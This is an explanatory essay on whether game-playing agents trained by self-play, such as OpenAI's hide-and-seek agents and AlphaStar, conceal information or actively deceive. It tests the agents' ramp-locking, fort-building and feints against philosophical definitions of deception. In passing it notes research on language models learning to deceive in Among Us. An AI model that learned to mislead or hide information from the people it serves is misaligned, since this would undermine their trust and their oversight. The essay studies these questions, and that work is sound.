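# Concealment and Active Deception in Agents Trained by Self-Play

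## How do game-playing agents learn tricks that nobody taught them?

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. Programs trained this way have reached champion level at backgammon, chess and Go. Some have also learned to wall themselves in, put tools out of an opponent's reach, hide their strength or bluff at cards, which can look like cunning to a human watching. No programmer wrote these habits into them. It is hard to say whether the habits amount to deception, because the word usually suggests that one mind wants another to be wrong, and it is not obvious that these programs have minds.

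*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek, built mostly at OpenAI. After seekers began using ramps to climb into the hiders' shelter, hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers were free to move. Another move comes from StarCraft II, a war game in which each player sees only what is near their own units. A player marches an army towards a base they don't plan to attack, the defender shifts troops to meet it, and the real attack comes elsewhere. This is a feint, a visible move that suggests one plan while the player carries out another, and its value comes from the opponent's response.

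Locking the ramp seems furtive, but it works whatever the seekers believe, because a seeker that knew exactly where the ramp was still couldn't drag it away. The march looks much more like a trick, since it works only if the defender reacts. But the army is real and might attack if nobody came to meet it, so a defender who sends troops may be making no mistake. The marching player may also be a network in which marching that way has tended to precede winning, with nothing inside it that represents what the defender thinks. We can't say more without knowing how these programs learn.

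### Learning from reward

The terms "agent", "observation", "action" and "reward" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes this process as a loop. An agent is whatever makes the decisions. At each step it receives an observation, which may cover only part of the game, and picks an action. The game changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. In hide-and-seek, the hiders get +1 if they are all hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite.

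An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes and remembers into an action. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The hide-and-seek agents had 1.6 million parameters. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, had 139 million during training (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

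Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones often counting for a little less. Albrecht and colleagues use the example of a Mars rover that must bring samples back to its base (+10). It can go straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of destroying itself (−10), or take a longer route past two sites, losing a point for each day's drive to a site and risking getting stuck (−3). The slope's average return is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. The longer route averages about 4.1 if each step of delay reduces a reward by 5 per cent. Nobody tells the rover which route is better, but it tries both many times and learns to take the one with the higher average return.

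In a neural network, "wins out" means a change in the parameters. The simplest scheme, the policy gradient, moves them after each game in the direction

u × ∇ log π(a | h; φ)

Here π(a | h; φ) is the probability that a policy with parameters φ gave to action a after the observations h, and u is the return that followed. The ∇ term is the direction in which a small change of parameters would make that action more probable. Actions therefore become more likely if they came before a high return and less likely if they came before a negative one. The formula has no term for the opponent or its beliefs. A policy that ends up misleading its opponents does so because misleading moves happened to come before good returns.

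### Playing against a copy

Against a fixed opponent, this process stops producing new tricks once the agent has learned to win, but in self-play the opponent keeps getting better. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. Some papers use the term more loosely, for any training in which all the players run the same learning algorithm.

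In the simplest form of self-play, a network starts with random parameters, so its first moves are nearly random. Copies of the network fill every seat and play a large batch of games, while the computer records what each copy observed, what it did and what reward it received. The learning rule uses these records to adjust the parameters, and copies of the adjusted network play the next batch. Each player then faces a slightly stronger opponent, because the opponent is the same network.

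In hide-and-seek, the hiders and seekers all run on the same network parameters, an arrangement called a shared policy. Each agent still acts on its own observations and memory, so sharing a policy does not mean sharing knowledge. Albrecht and colleagues think a shared policy makes little sense where players have different roles, as attackers and defenders do in football. The hide-and-seek network presumably avoids this problem because each agent also observes which team it is on, so the same parameters can produce a hider's behaviour in one agent and a seeker's in another. Baker and colleagues got the same six stages of strategy from separate networks, but these needed more games, so sharing only made training more efficient.

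A new trick on one side forces the other side to adapt, which in turn forces the first to find another trick. Suppose, in an example from Albrecht and colleagues, that one chess player finds a weak opening that works only because the other has not yet learned the reply. The opening wins games, so the first player uses it more and more. The second player then meets it constantly, and any reply that beats it is rewarded often. Once the second player has learned such a reply, the opening loses, and the first player has to find something else. The rules and the reward stay the same throughout, but which moves win depends on what the opponent has learned. In hide-and-seek, for example, locking up a ramp doesn't help a hider until the seekers learn to climb ramps.

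Researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum, because each player's behaviour determines what the others have to learn. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) describes a "moving curriculum" in a card game, where opponents are weak at first and get stronger as the agent improves. There, training against the current policy did slightly better than training against saved earlier versions, but the training budget was small, and a longer run might have favoured the more varied opponents.

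Plain self-play can cycle without lasting improvement. Vinyals and colleagues note that A may defeat B and B defeat C while A loses to C, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a policy that keeps adapting to its latest opponent can repeat the same loop indefinitely. It may also forget how to beat earlier opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to keep frozen copies of past policies and train against a mixture of them, preferably one that leaves out opponents the agent always beats. In a scaled-down test of AlphaStar's training, an agent that had only ever played its current self was strong, but its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46 per cent. Playing half of the games against selected past versions raised that average to 71 per cent. This matters for judging tricks, since a trick may work only against the agent's current opponents,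 as when a feint beats a copy that chases every army but fails against one that ignores them.

### What the player cannot see

In Go, both players see every stone, so a player can hide a plan but nothing on the board. Zhang and colleagues compare Go with Texas Hold'em poker, where each player holds cards that the others cannot see. This condition, in which a player sees only part of the state of the game, is called partial observability. A hide-and-seek agent sees other agents and objects only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the line of sight. In StarCraft, the "fog of war" covers whatever a player's own units cannot see.

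An agent in this position needs a memory, because a box that was on the left a moment ago is probably still there even if the agent has since turned away. The ideal memory would be what Albrecht and colleagues call a belief state, a list of all the states the game might be in, with a probability for each, which the agent revises after every observation. Suppose a scout thinks an enemy army is equally likely to be in the north or the south. It looks north, where it would spot the army four times out of five if the army were there, and sees nothing. Multiplying each probability by the chance of seeing nothing gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for north and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for south. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become one sixth and five sixths.

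The exact calculation is impractical in a real game because it needs probabilities that a learning agent does not have, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. It also needs the opponent's policy, because where an unseen army has probably gone depends on how its owner plays. So designers use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next and updates it with every new observation. AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents both use a common type called long short-term memory (LSTM). Nobody decides what the numbers mean, but they come to carry information about things out of view because a policy with that information gets more reward. The technical term "belief state" does not settle whether a network believes anything.

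Hidden information also enters training through a value estimator, or critic, a network usually trained alongside the policy to predict the return from the current position. The computer can then score an action by how much better things turned out than predicted, which is the reward just received plus the new prediction minus the old one. If the critic predicts 0.2 before a hider locks a ramp and 0.5 afterwards, with no reward in between and no discount for delay, the move scores 0.3 and becomes more likely, long before the game's outcome is known.

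The critic is used only during training, so it can be given information that the players don't have. Baker and colleagues gave theirs the full state of the game, including what the players could not see. When they restricted it to what a player sees, with the same amount of computing, the agents learned to use ramps but never to defend against them. AlphaStar's critic also received the opponent's observations, which raised the average win rate from 22 per cent to 82 in a test against fixed opponents. However, Albrecht and colleagues report a theoretical analysis in which extra information does not improve the guarantee of convergence and can make the updates noisier.

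The critic is used only during training. The finished policy never receives the hidden information, but its behavior has been shaped by the scores of a critic that did. A hider may therefore act as though it were tracking what the seekers can see, when it has only learned moves that the critic scored well. Good timing alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent tracks what its opponent can see.

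### Three senses of "nobody designed it"

Writers on these agents often call their behaviour emergent, and the word covers at least three different claims.

Nobody programmed the agents' behaviour with the ramp. The designers let them grab and lock objects, but wrote no rule about when to do so.

A stronger claim is that nobody directly rewarded the trick. The hide-and-seek reward depends only on who can see whom, apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, and Baker and colleagues stress that it contains no explicit incentive to touch an object. *AI Deception* (2025) uses the term deceptive reinforcement learning for cases where the designers build a deceptive objective into the training, although the agent may still find a ruse that no one foresaw. AlphaStar falls between these cases. Its main reward was for winning, but some of its training added rewards for following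 human players' build orders, the sequences in which they produce buildings and units.

The third claim is that the behaviour was absent from any human data the agent learned from. The hide-and-seek agents had no human games to copy. AlphaStar, however, began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people, and human players feint. If it marches an army towards a base and turns away, we can't tell from the move itself whether AlphaStar discovered it or learned it from those games. The claim is even harder to make for agents built on language models, because their training text is full of people lying to one another. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the party game Among Us, concludes from earlier experiments that deception emerges from optimization under partial observability and social reward. That can be true of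 a language model in the first two senses and still leave open how much of the deception came from its training text.

### Blocking, hiding and misleading

However a behaviour arose, it can obstruct the opponent, conceal something from it, or actively deceive it. A family going on holiday can protect their house in all three ways. Bolting the back door is obstruction, which physically changes what someone else can do or see. Its effect doesn't depend on what that person believes, so the bolt keeps out even a burglar who knows about it. Telling nobody in the street about the trip is concealment, which keeps others from learning something true without giving them evidence for something false. Setting a lamp on a timer to come on every evening in the empty house is active deception, which produces a cue that moves someone towards a false belief.

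A single act can fall into more than one category. A drawn curtain is a physical barrier, and it also keeps passers-by from learning whether anyone is in. A shelter that hiders build from boxes is somewhat similar. The locked ramp seems closer to a bolt on a door, and the marching army seems closer to a lamp left on in an empty house, provided that the defender comes to expect an attack that isn't coming.

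Much AI research draws these lines differently. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* uses "deception" to cover falsifying a claim, hiding information and speaking in ways that invite a false belief. *AI Deception* counts dissimulation as a passive form of deception and contrasts it with fabricating an alternative reality for the observer. Under either definition, the family that keeps quiet about its holiday may already be deceiving the neighbours, so an experimenter will count more deceptive acts than one who counts only active tricks such as the lamp.

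## Where do philosophers divide concealing from deceiving?

If a family goes on holiday without telling the neighbours, the neighbours may wrongly assume that somebody is at home. Philosophers disagree about whether silence like this is deception. Much depends on whether deceiving people requires leaving them with a false belief or whether keeping a true belief from them is enough. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception about as broadly as possible in "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), and later writers have mostly argued over how much to narrow their definition.

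### Eight ways to deceive

Chisholm and Feehan distinguish eight kinds of deception, based on four effects on the victim's beliefs. The victim may gain a false belief, keep one they would otherwise have dropped, lose a true belief, or never gain one they would otherwise have had. The deceiver may bring about any of these by doing something (deception by commission) or may let it happen (deception by omission). The philosopher James Mahon gives examples of most of the eight kinds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008).

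| What happens to the victim | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Andrew writes a book that pretends to prove there are vampires in England, and Ben believes it | You know that your company forced out its chief executive, and you let a colleague read that he resigned for his health |
| Keeps a false belief | Ben starts to doubt the vampires, so Andrew writes him a second book | A parent doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
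| Loses a true belief | You distract a forgetful person so that a memory goes for good | You see the distraction coming and do nothing to stop it |
| Never gains a true belief | You hide part of the newspaper so that someone won't learn of a distant earthquake | You know about the earthquake and don't mention it |

Most people would describe the bottom row as keeping someone in the dark. The reader with the missing page has no beliefs about the earthquake, so he has no false ones. The family's silence about its holiday also belongs in the bottom row, under omission.

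Much ordinary play in any game with hidden information also counts as deception on Chisholm and Feehan's scheme. A poker player who holds her cards face down prevents the others from learning what they are, and by not announcing her hand she allows them to remain ignorant of it. On this scheme she has deceived the table in two ways before she bets, simply by following the rules. A hider who locks a ramp in full view of the seekers has only obstructed them, even on this scheme, because the act changes nobody's beliefs for the worse.

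Chisholm and Feehan don't think a deceiver has to intend anything. In Mahon's example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away thinking the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan can say that Steffi deceived Paul by accident. Many other philosophers think nobody can deceive by accident, and would say only that she misled him.

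### Ignorance and error

Mahon would not count the cases in the lower half of the table as deception, because he holds that a deceiver has to make people mistaken, not just ignorant. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken (it is Tallinn). In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. The clients lose many true beliefs, but erasing those beliefs does not deceive them. Chisholm and Feehan admitted that Augustine and Aquinas did not describe hiding the truth as deception.

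On Mahon's own definition, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have, or keep, a false belief that the deceiver knows or truly believes to be false. The deceiver must do so by bringing about evidence on which those people base the belief. The evidence requirement rules out some odd cases. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, Andrew has caused a false belief but hasn't deceived him. Mahon says the same if Andrew gets Ben to read a misleading book that somebody else wrote. That seems too strict, since choosing a misleading book for someone to read looks like a fairly standard way to deceive them. But the general idea fits games well, because marching an army across the map gives the opponent evidence, while keeping it out of sight gives them none.

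Thomas Carson also requires a false belief but sets a weaker condition on the deceiver, who need only lack the belief himself. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe. He convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Carson would say that Michael deceived her, even though he didn't think what he told her was false. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson distinguishes deception in this sense from withholding information and from preventing people from acquiring true beliefs. Chisholm and Feehan had counted both as deception.

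"Deceive" is also a success word, unlike "lie". If Sophie says that she got no homework today and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has lied but hasn't deceived Nicole. Similarly, a bluff that the opponent sees through is at most an attempt at deception, on either Mahon's definition or Carson's. To show that an agent deceived its opponent, an experimenter therefore has to look at the opponent as well as the move, because counting bluffs from the bluffer's cards alone only counts attempts.

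Neither philosopher thinks that a deceiver has to say or show anything false. In an old joke that Mahon retells, Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel truthfully answers, "To Pinsk." Pavel expects Trofim to take this for a lie and conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim did, Pavel would have deceived him with the truth, though in the joke Trofim sees through the plan and calls him a liar anyway. So a move can be deceptive even if everything the opponent saw was real, as the marching army in StarCraft is.

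Ignorance is harder to separate from error in practice than in the Estonian example, because people who lack information tend to assume whatever they would normally expect. A player who sees no sign of an enemy army may well conclude that it is at home. If the army is hiding behind a ridge, that belief is false, even though nobody produced any evidence for it. This still isn't deception on Mahon's definition, although the player is just as wrong as if the enemy had put up dummy tents.

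### When silence misleads

Joseph Ellin's position falls between the two. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes him as saying that deliberately withholding information is deception only if it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. On this view, the person who never hears about the earthquake is merely ignorant. The neighbours who conclude that the family is at home could have been deceived, but only if the family's silence led them to think so.

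But silence doesn't usually lead people to believe anything unless they expected to hear something. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from a California court, where a prospective juror named Eric Meza stayed silent and kept his hand down when the court questioned the jury pool. The court took this as a "no", which was false, and found him guilty of perjury. His silence worked as a statement because everybody in the room knew what it meant. Even Mahon, who says that there is no such thing as a lie of omission, accepts that a person can lie by keeping silent where silence is an agreed signal, and can deceive by silence in a wider range of cases.

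Dynel (2020), in *To Say the Least*, explains deceptive withholding through the ordinary rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had argued that listeners expect a speaker, among other things, to give as much information as the exchange calls for and to avoid saying anything the speaker believes is false. A speaker who secretly gives too little information exploits the first expectation. The listener assumes that nothing important is missing and so infers something the speaker knows is untrue.

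Suppose someone has eaten every biscuit in the tin and, when asked, admits to eating "some". The hearer will take this to mean there are biscuits left. Other writers have treated using a weaker word like "some" in place of "all" as withholding information. Dynel thinks such cases are better classed as lies, because she counts the unspoken "not all" as part of what the speaker said.

Psychologists who study interrogation treat the distinction differently. *Verbal indicators of omission lies* (2026) uses "omission lie" for any case in which someone deliberately leaves out information they want to hide, which removes the distinction between withholding and lying.

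Dynel's account doesn't easily apply to a game without speech. StarCraft opponents don't expect each other to be informative, so a player who reveals nothing breaks no rule of conversation. The account becomes useful once agents can talk. An agent would clearly be withholding deceptively if it truthfully reported only part of what it saw to a listener who assumed the report was complete.

People can also expect to hear something because someone owes it to them. A contributor to AskPhilosophers points out that a lawyer or an agent has a duty to tell a client what is relevant, and can betray the client's trust by omission. Enemy combatants have no such duty, and a sports team needn't tell its rivals that they are preparing for the wrong play. A duty to disclose affects both whether silence is blameworthy and what it is evidence of. If my lawyer doesn't mention a problem with the contract, I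 can reasonably infer that there isn't one, but I can't infer anything from an enemy general's silence about an attack.

Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) defines secrecy as intentional concealment and leaves open whether it is wrong. Bok thinks a lie always needs a justification, but some secrets don't. This seems right for games, where hiding one's plans is part of playing properly. It also means we can say an agent hides something without accusing it of wrongdoing.

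Jennifer Lackey complicated the vocabulary in a 2013 paper by separating deceiving someone, which involves aiming at a false belief, from being deceptive. Krstić (2021) reports her view that a liar need only intend to be deceptive, and that this may involve only concealing information.

The bald-faced lie, which nobody expects anyone to believe, prompted this. In Carson's example, a student tells the dean that he didn't cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he did, but also that the dean punishes only those who confess. He can't be hoping to give the dean a false belief. Lackey can still call him deceptive because he is withholding a confession.

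Critics reply that bald-faced lies aren't deceptive in any plausible sense, and it is hard to see what the student conceals about the cheating from a dean who knows all about it. Krstić adds the case of what he calls a "tell-tale" lie, where the addressee learns the truth from the lie, which is close to the opposite of concealment. Even if Lackey is wrong about lies, her distinction could apply to hidden armies, so that a player who hides one would be "deceptive" without deceiving anybody. But a reader who sees "deceptive" in a paper about game-playing agents could easily take it to mean that somebody acquired a false belief.

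### Hiding the real and showing the false

People who plan ruses professionally care less about what they owe the enemy. *Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) draws on military history, conjuring tricks and animal camouflage. It defines deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and divides it into hiding the real and showing the false, with three tactics under each.

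Masking, the simplest way to hide something, makes it blend into its surroundings or disappear from view. The Soviet navy once moved a submarine from Murmansk to Cuba by sailing it directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covered the submarine's own. Repackaging hides a thing by disguising it as something else, as when an armed ship passes for a small freighter until its target comes close.

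Dazzling is used when the enemy already knows the thing is there. In 1944, General Patton's planners knew they couldn't hide the Third Army's move to relieve Bastogne from the Germans, so they sent movement orders to five Patton "armies", only one of which existed.

Showing can take the form of mimicking, inventing or decoying. Mimicking copies one or more features of something real. At Liège in 1914, a German force of about 20,000 men wore the identifying patches of units from five corps to look like an army of about 150,000, and the Belgians withdrew their infantry screen. Inventing creates a new false thing. In the Second World War, the British gave a corpse the identity of a fictional officer and let it wash up in Spain with misleading papers for the Germans to find. Decoying offers a false alternative to an enemy who knows that something is coming, as when a quarterback looks left and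 runs right. A feint in StarCraft is also a form of decoying.

Bell and Whaley count both hiding what is real and showing what is false as deception, because they define deception by the difference between the world and what the victim believes about it. A rubber tank can create that difference, and so can camouflage, as when a general believes that a valley full of camouflaged guns is empty.

They also think that nobody can show the false without hiding the real. The quarterback's glance to the left works only while he hides his intention to go right. Hiding is therefore the more basic of the two, and it can occur alone. The planning is much the same for both. The planner picks some features, combines them into a ruse and hopes that the target accepts it, which the planner can't control.

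The US National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) likewise counts both hiding and showing as deception. In AI, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) use the term more narrowly in *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, which is about planning a route so that an observer can't tell where the traveller is heading. They keep Bell and Whaley's six tactics and add one to each group, but call the hiding group "denial" and only the showing group "deception".

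Earlier studies include examples of both concealment and deception. In one, drones scouting a route for a ground force flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defender could not tell from the flights which road the force would take. Xu and colleagues call this denial. In another, robot "squirrels" visited empty food caches whenever they judged they were being watched, and kept their food for longer as a result. This is deception, because the visits direct a thief to the wrong place.

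This is closer to how Mahon and Carson use the word "deception", but the line between hiding and showing differs from theirs. Bell and Whaley classify an armed ship that looks like a freighter as repackaging, which is a form of hiding. But the ship also gives every passing captain evidence for something false, so Mahon would readily call it deception, while Xu and colleagues would have to call it denial. "Hiding" therefore covers some tactics that only keep the enemy ignorant, like the submarine beneath the merchant ship, and some that give the enemy a false belief.

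Xu and colleagues also mention a game-theoretic result from João Hespanha on the limits of showing. A player may gain by manipulating what the opponent sees, up to a point. If the player can manipulate too much, an intelligent opponent no longer has reason to believe the observations and decides as though it had seen nothing. The attempt to mislead then becomes denial, because it only keeps the opponent uninformed.

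### Making someone less sure

The example of Patton's five armies is a problem for the view that deception requires a false belief. Suppose the German staff had been fairly confident, correctly, about where the Third Army was going, and that after intercepting five sets of orders they gave each destination a probability of about one fifth. They needn't have believed anything false to become much less sure of something true, and presumably they made worse decisions because of it.

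Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue that deception under uncertainty consists in covertly manipulating how the victim responds, and doesn't have to add a false premise to the victim's reasoning. If they are right, someone can deceive a victim just by changing a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), as long as they do it covertly and in order to steer what the victim does. The German staff can then have been deceived without being certain of anything false.

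This suits games well, since players nearly always act on guesses, but it may be too broad. Almost any visible move shifts an opponent's credences a little, and simply building a strong army also changes the opponent's behaviour. The definition has to rely mostly on the word "covert" to exclude such cases, and it isn't obvious what would be covert about a move that both players can see. Presumably the purpose of the move stays hidden.

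*Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* concludes that deception and manipulation only partly overlap, so neither is a type of the other. Changing a credence may still matter to deception even if covert manipulation is the wrong definition of it.

### The packed bag

In one of Kant's cases, a man packs a bag as though he were going on holiday. He makes no statement, so on the traditional definition he can't be lying. But he wants a thief to see the bag, conclude that the house will be empty and walk into a trap.

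If the thief falls for the trick, nearly everyone agrees that the man deceived him. Chisholm and Feehan would put the case in the top left corner of their table, as a false belief gained through something the man did. It fits Mahon's account because the bag is the evidence that misleads the thief, and Carson's because the man caused the false belief on purpose. Ellin explicitly counts actions that convey a false impression. Bell and Whaley would call it mimicking, since the man copies one feature of a real departure. Lackey can say both that the man was deceptive and that he deceived the thief.

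Some numbers show where the graded view differs. Say that the thief starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the man is going away. He also thinks that people who are about to travel leave a packed bag in view nine times out of ten, and that people who are staying at home do so one time in ten. When he sees the bag, his credence that the man is leaving rises to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

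If the thief breaks into any house that is more likely than not to be empty, he will come. Mahon and Carson must settle whether a credence of 0.79 amounts to believing that the man is leaving, but Krstić and Saville don't have to, because for them it matters that the man covertly got the thief to do something he would not otherwise have done.

Suppose the thief's credence had started at 5 per cent. The same bag raises it to about 32 per cent, a large move in the wrong direction, but he stays at home, so his behaviour hasn't changed. The man has at most tried to deceive him, on Krstić and Saville's view as well as on the stricter ones.

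The accounts stop agreeing if the man really is going away and packs behind closed curtains so that no thief will find out. He has prevented the thief from gaining a true belief. Chisholm and Feehan still call this deception, and so do Bell and Whaley, who would classify it as masking. Mahon and Carson say that he has kept the thief in the dark. Bok would call it a secret, and Lackey could call it deceptive without saying that he deceived anyone. For Ellin, the answer would depend on whether the thief then drew a false conclusion. The accounts disagree most about this case, which is also the one that most resembles an army in the fog of war.

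Dynel's account hardly applies to the man until somebody talks to him. If a neighbour asks whether he is going away and he replies, "Well, I've packed a bag", he has told the truth but left out the important part. The neighbour will assume the answer is complete and draw the wrong conclusion. The man's relationship to the other person also matters. He has no duty to tell a thief anything, but if he has promised to tell his lodger whenever he goes away, even his silence will lead the lodger to believe he is staying.

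The man might also have packed the bag for a charity shop, with no thought of thieves, and left it by the window. The thief sees it and makes the same mistake. Chisholm and Feehan can call this accidental deception, while Carson would say that the man misled the thief without deceiving him. On a functional account such as *Deception as Mimicry*, the answer would depend on what the behaviour is for, which is how biologists can call insects deceptive without supposing that they intend anything.

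### What to ask about a move

Together, the accounts give four questions to ask about any suspicious move in a game. Did the player produce a cue? Did the opponent end up with a false belief? Did the player owe the opponent the information? Did the player intend the effect?

The bag in the window differs from the bag behind the curtains because it provides a cue. A cue here is something the opponent can observe that makes a false conclusion look more likely. An army that stays out of sight doesn't provide one, though the opponent may still guess wrongly about where it is. A locked ramp doesn't provide one either if the seekers can learn from it only that the ramp is locked.

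Testing for false belief requires looking at the opponent. A defender who sends troops to meet a marching army isn't necessarily mistaken, since it may only have thought an attack there likely enough to guard against. On the graded view, the march may still count as deception if it changed both the defender's estimate and its actions. On either view, the evidence has to come from how the opponent's expectations changed, which researchers have ways to measure.

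In most games, it is easy to settle whether a player has to disclose information. Opponents in StarCraft or poker owe each other nothing beyond what the rules require, so a player's silence gives no cue. This no longer holds when agents can make promises, or when one of them is supposed to report to a partner.

Intention is much harder to establish. Mahon and Carson require it for deception, while Chisholm and Feehan don't. We could ask the man what his bag was for, or see whether he was waiting behind the door. A trained policy may offer no such evidence. The thief's mistake doesn't establish intention either, since he would make the same one whether the bag was meant to fool him or was going to the charity shop.

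## Do OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents deceive anyone?

The hiders in OpenAI's game win mostly by physically preventing the seekers from seeing them. Most of what they learn would work just as well against seekers that knew where everything was, so the game requires less secrecy than the word "hide" suggests.

### What counts as hidden

In the version that Baker and colleagues studied most, one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The play area has a random layout of walls and rooms, along with two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. An agent can grab the closest object in front of it and drag it. It can also lock an object in place, after which only the agent's team can unlock it.

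A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 (40 per cent) are a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. The usual +1 or −1 applies in each of the other 144 steps, so a team of hiders that stays out of view to the end collects 144 points.

The reward depends only on lines of sight, so a seeker loses a point at every step that a box blocks its view of a hider, even if it knows exactly which box the hider is behind. Unlike in the children's game, a hider doesn't need to keep its location secret. It could announce where it was and still do very well if it were locked in a room where the seekers couldn't see it.

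### What a seeker can see

Secrecy also depends on whether the seekers can watch the hiders prepare. Baker and colleagues describe the seekers as immobilised during the preparation phase but don't mention their vision being blocked. The usual 135-degree cone of vision applies, and OpenAI's announcement adds that an agent gets no information about objects out of its view. However, each agent also has 30 range sensors arranged in a circle around it and observes how much preparation time is left.

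A seeker facing the right way can watch the hiders drag a ramp to the edge and lock it. If it can neither move nor turn, its cone of vision covers at most three eighths of the directions around it, and walls may block part of that. Some hiders will therefore work in view of a seeker and others won't, depending on where the game places everyone. If hiders preferred to work where no seeker was looking, that would be a sign of concealment, but Baker and colleagues don't report whether they do.

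It is less obvious whether a seeker can see that an object is locked. Baker and colleagues list an object's position, velocity and size among the things an agent observes, but not whether it is locked. However, the locking code in OpenAI's release of the game, *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, adds to an agent's observations whether an object is locked, whether that agent locked it and whether its team did. A seeker that sees that a ramp is locked, and that its own team didn't lock it, has enough information to work out that the hiders did.

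Another part of the program could remove these facts before they reach the network. That would be an odd choice, because a hider would then have to remember which of its boxes it had locked. The code also makes locked objects glow, but this must be for human viewers, since the agents receive lists of numbers, not pictures.

### The six stages

The agents went through six stages of strategy, all running on one shared policy.

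At first, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away, often behind a wall or a loose object. Before the hider runs, the seeker can see it and go to it. Afterwards the seeker can still go anywhere, but it has to work out where to look. That isn't hard if it saw the hider go behind a wall, but it may have no idea where the hider is if the hider left during the preparation phase, outside the seeker's cone of vision. This is concealment, and the hiders depend most on the seekers' ignorance at this stage, because a seeker with a complete map would walk round the wall.

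After about 25 million games, the hiders begin to build forts. They push boxes together or against a wall, lock them and stay inside. When there are several hiders, they often fetch one box each. A seeker can then only walk around the outside and can't see in, but it can infer a lot.

Suppose the hiders are equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and that they shut themselves in a fort in nine games out of ten. Suppose also that when they are somewhere else, a given room contains a closed ring of boxes only one time in fifty. When a seeker finds a closed ring in the first room, the probability that the hiders are in there rises from 25 per cent to

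0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.225 / 0.24 ≈ 0.94

The hiders' fort gives away their position almost completely, but it still protects them after the seekers find it, because the seekers can't see them. The fort does conceal a few things. A seeker that hasn't found it yet learns no more about the hiders than if they were behind an ordinary wall, and a seeker standing outside can't see how many hiders are in it.

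A variant of the game supports this reading. Baker and colleagues put five food pellets close together near the center of the play area. A hider could eat only when it was near the food and the seekers could see none of the hiders. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food, which was probably the most predictable place they could have chosen, since the seekers could see the food too. The hiders still ate more as their forts improved, until the seekers learned to climb in.

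After another 75 million games in the main version, a seeker drags a ramp up to the fort, runs up it and jumps inside. The seekers couldn't get into the fort before, and from inside they can see everything. The fort also blocks the hiders' view, so they may not see the ramp coming, but this is a side effect of where they chose to sit.

The hiders learn to stop this within about 10 million more games, by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area, far from where they will build. (The intervals given for these stages add up to about 110 million games. In a separate measurement of training time, the standard set-up took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to get this far.)

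A seeker that looks towards the edge can still see the ramp and, apparently, that it is locked, so it can infer that it won't be able to bring the ramp to the fort. In the code, locking an object limits its movement to its present position, so no agent can move it while it is locked. The hiders would gain slightly if a seeker wrongly thought the ramp was free and wasted time walking over to it, but knowing that the ramp was locked would not help a seeker get in.

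Moving the ramp to the far edge conceals it a little, because the seekers may take longer to find it. The hiders come closer to hiding a tool in a simpler version of the game, which has a single room in one corner and a ramp that can't be locked. They pull the ramp into the room with them and block the doorways with boxes, which puts it out of sight and out of reach. But remembering where the ramp was wouldn't help the seekers, because they need it to get into the room.

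Baker and colleagues thought the ramp defence would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb ramps that were locked in place. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp to get on top of the box, and then rides the box to the fort. This works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it.

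Box surfing, as the researchers call it, also shows that the earlier ramp defence hadn't left the seekers with a wrong idea of where the ramps were or what could be done with them at this point in training. The seekers went to the ramps where the hiders had left them and climbed them, which is still possible when a ramp is locked.

The hiders respond by locking all the boxes they aren't using before they build. A seeker can then see a box and a ramp but can't bring them together. Teams of two hiders lock 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three lock 36 per cent more. The hiders' average reward keeps falling even after they discover this defence, probably because the smaller teams often run out of time before they have locked everything. More secrecy wouldn't help them much, since a seeker can use any box that is still loose when the preparation phase ends.

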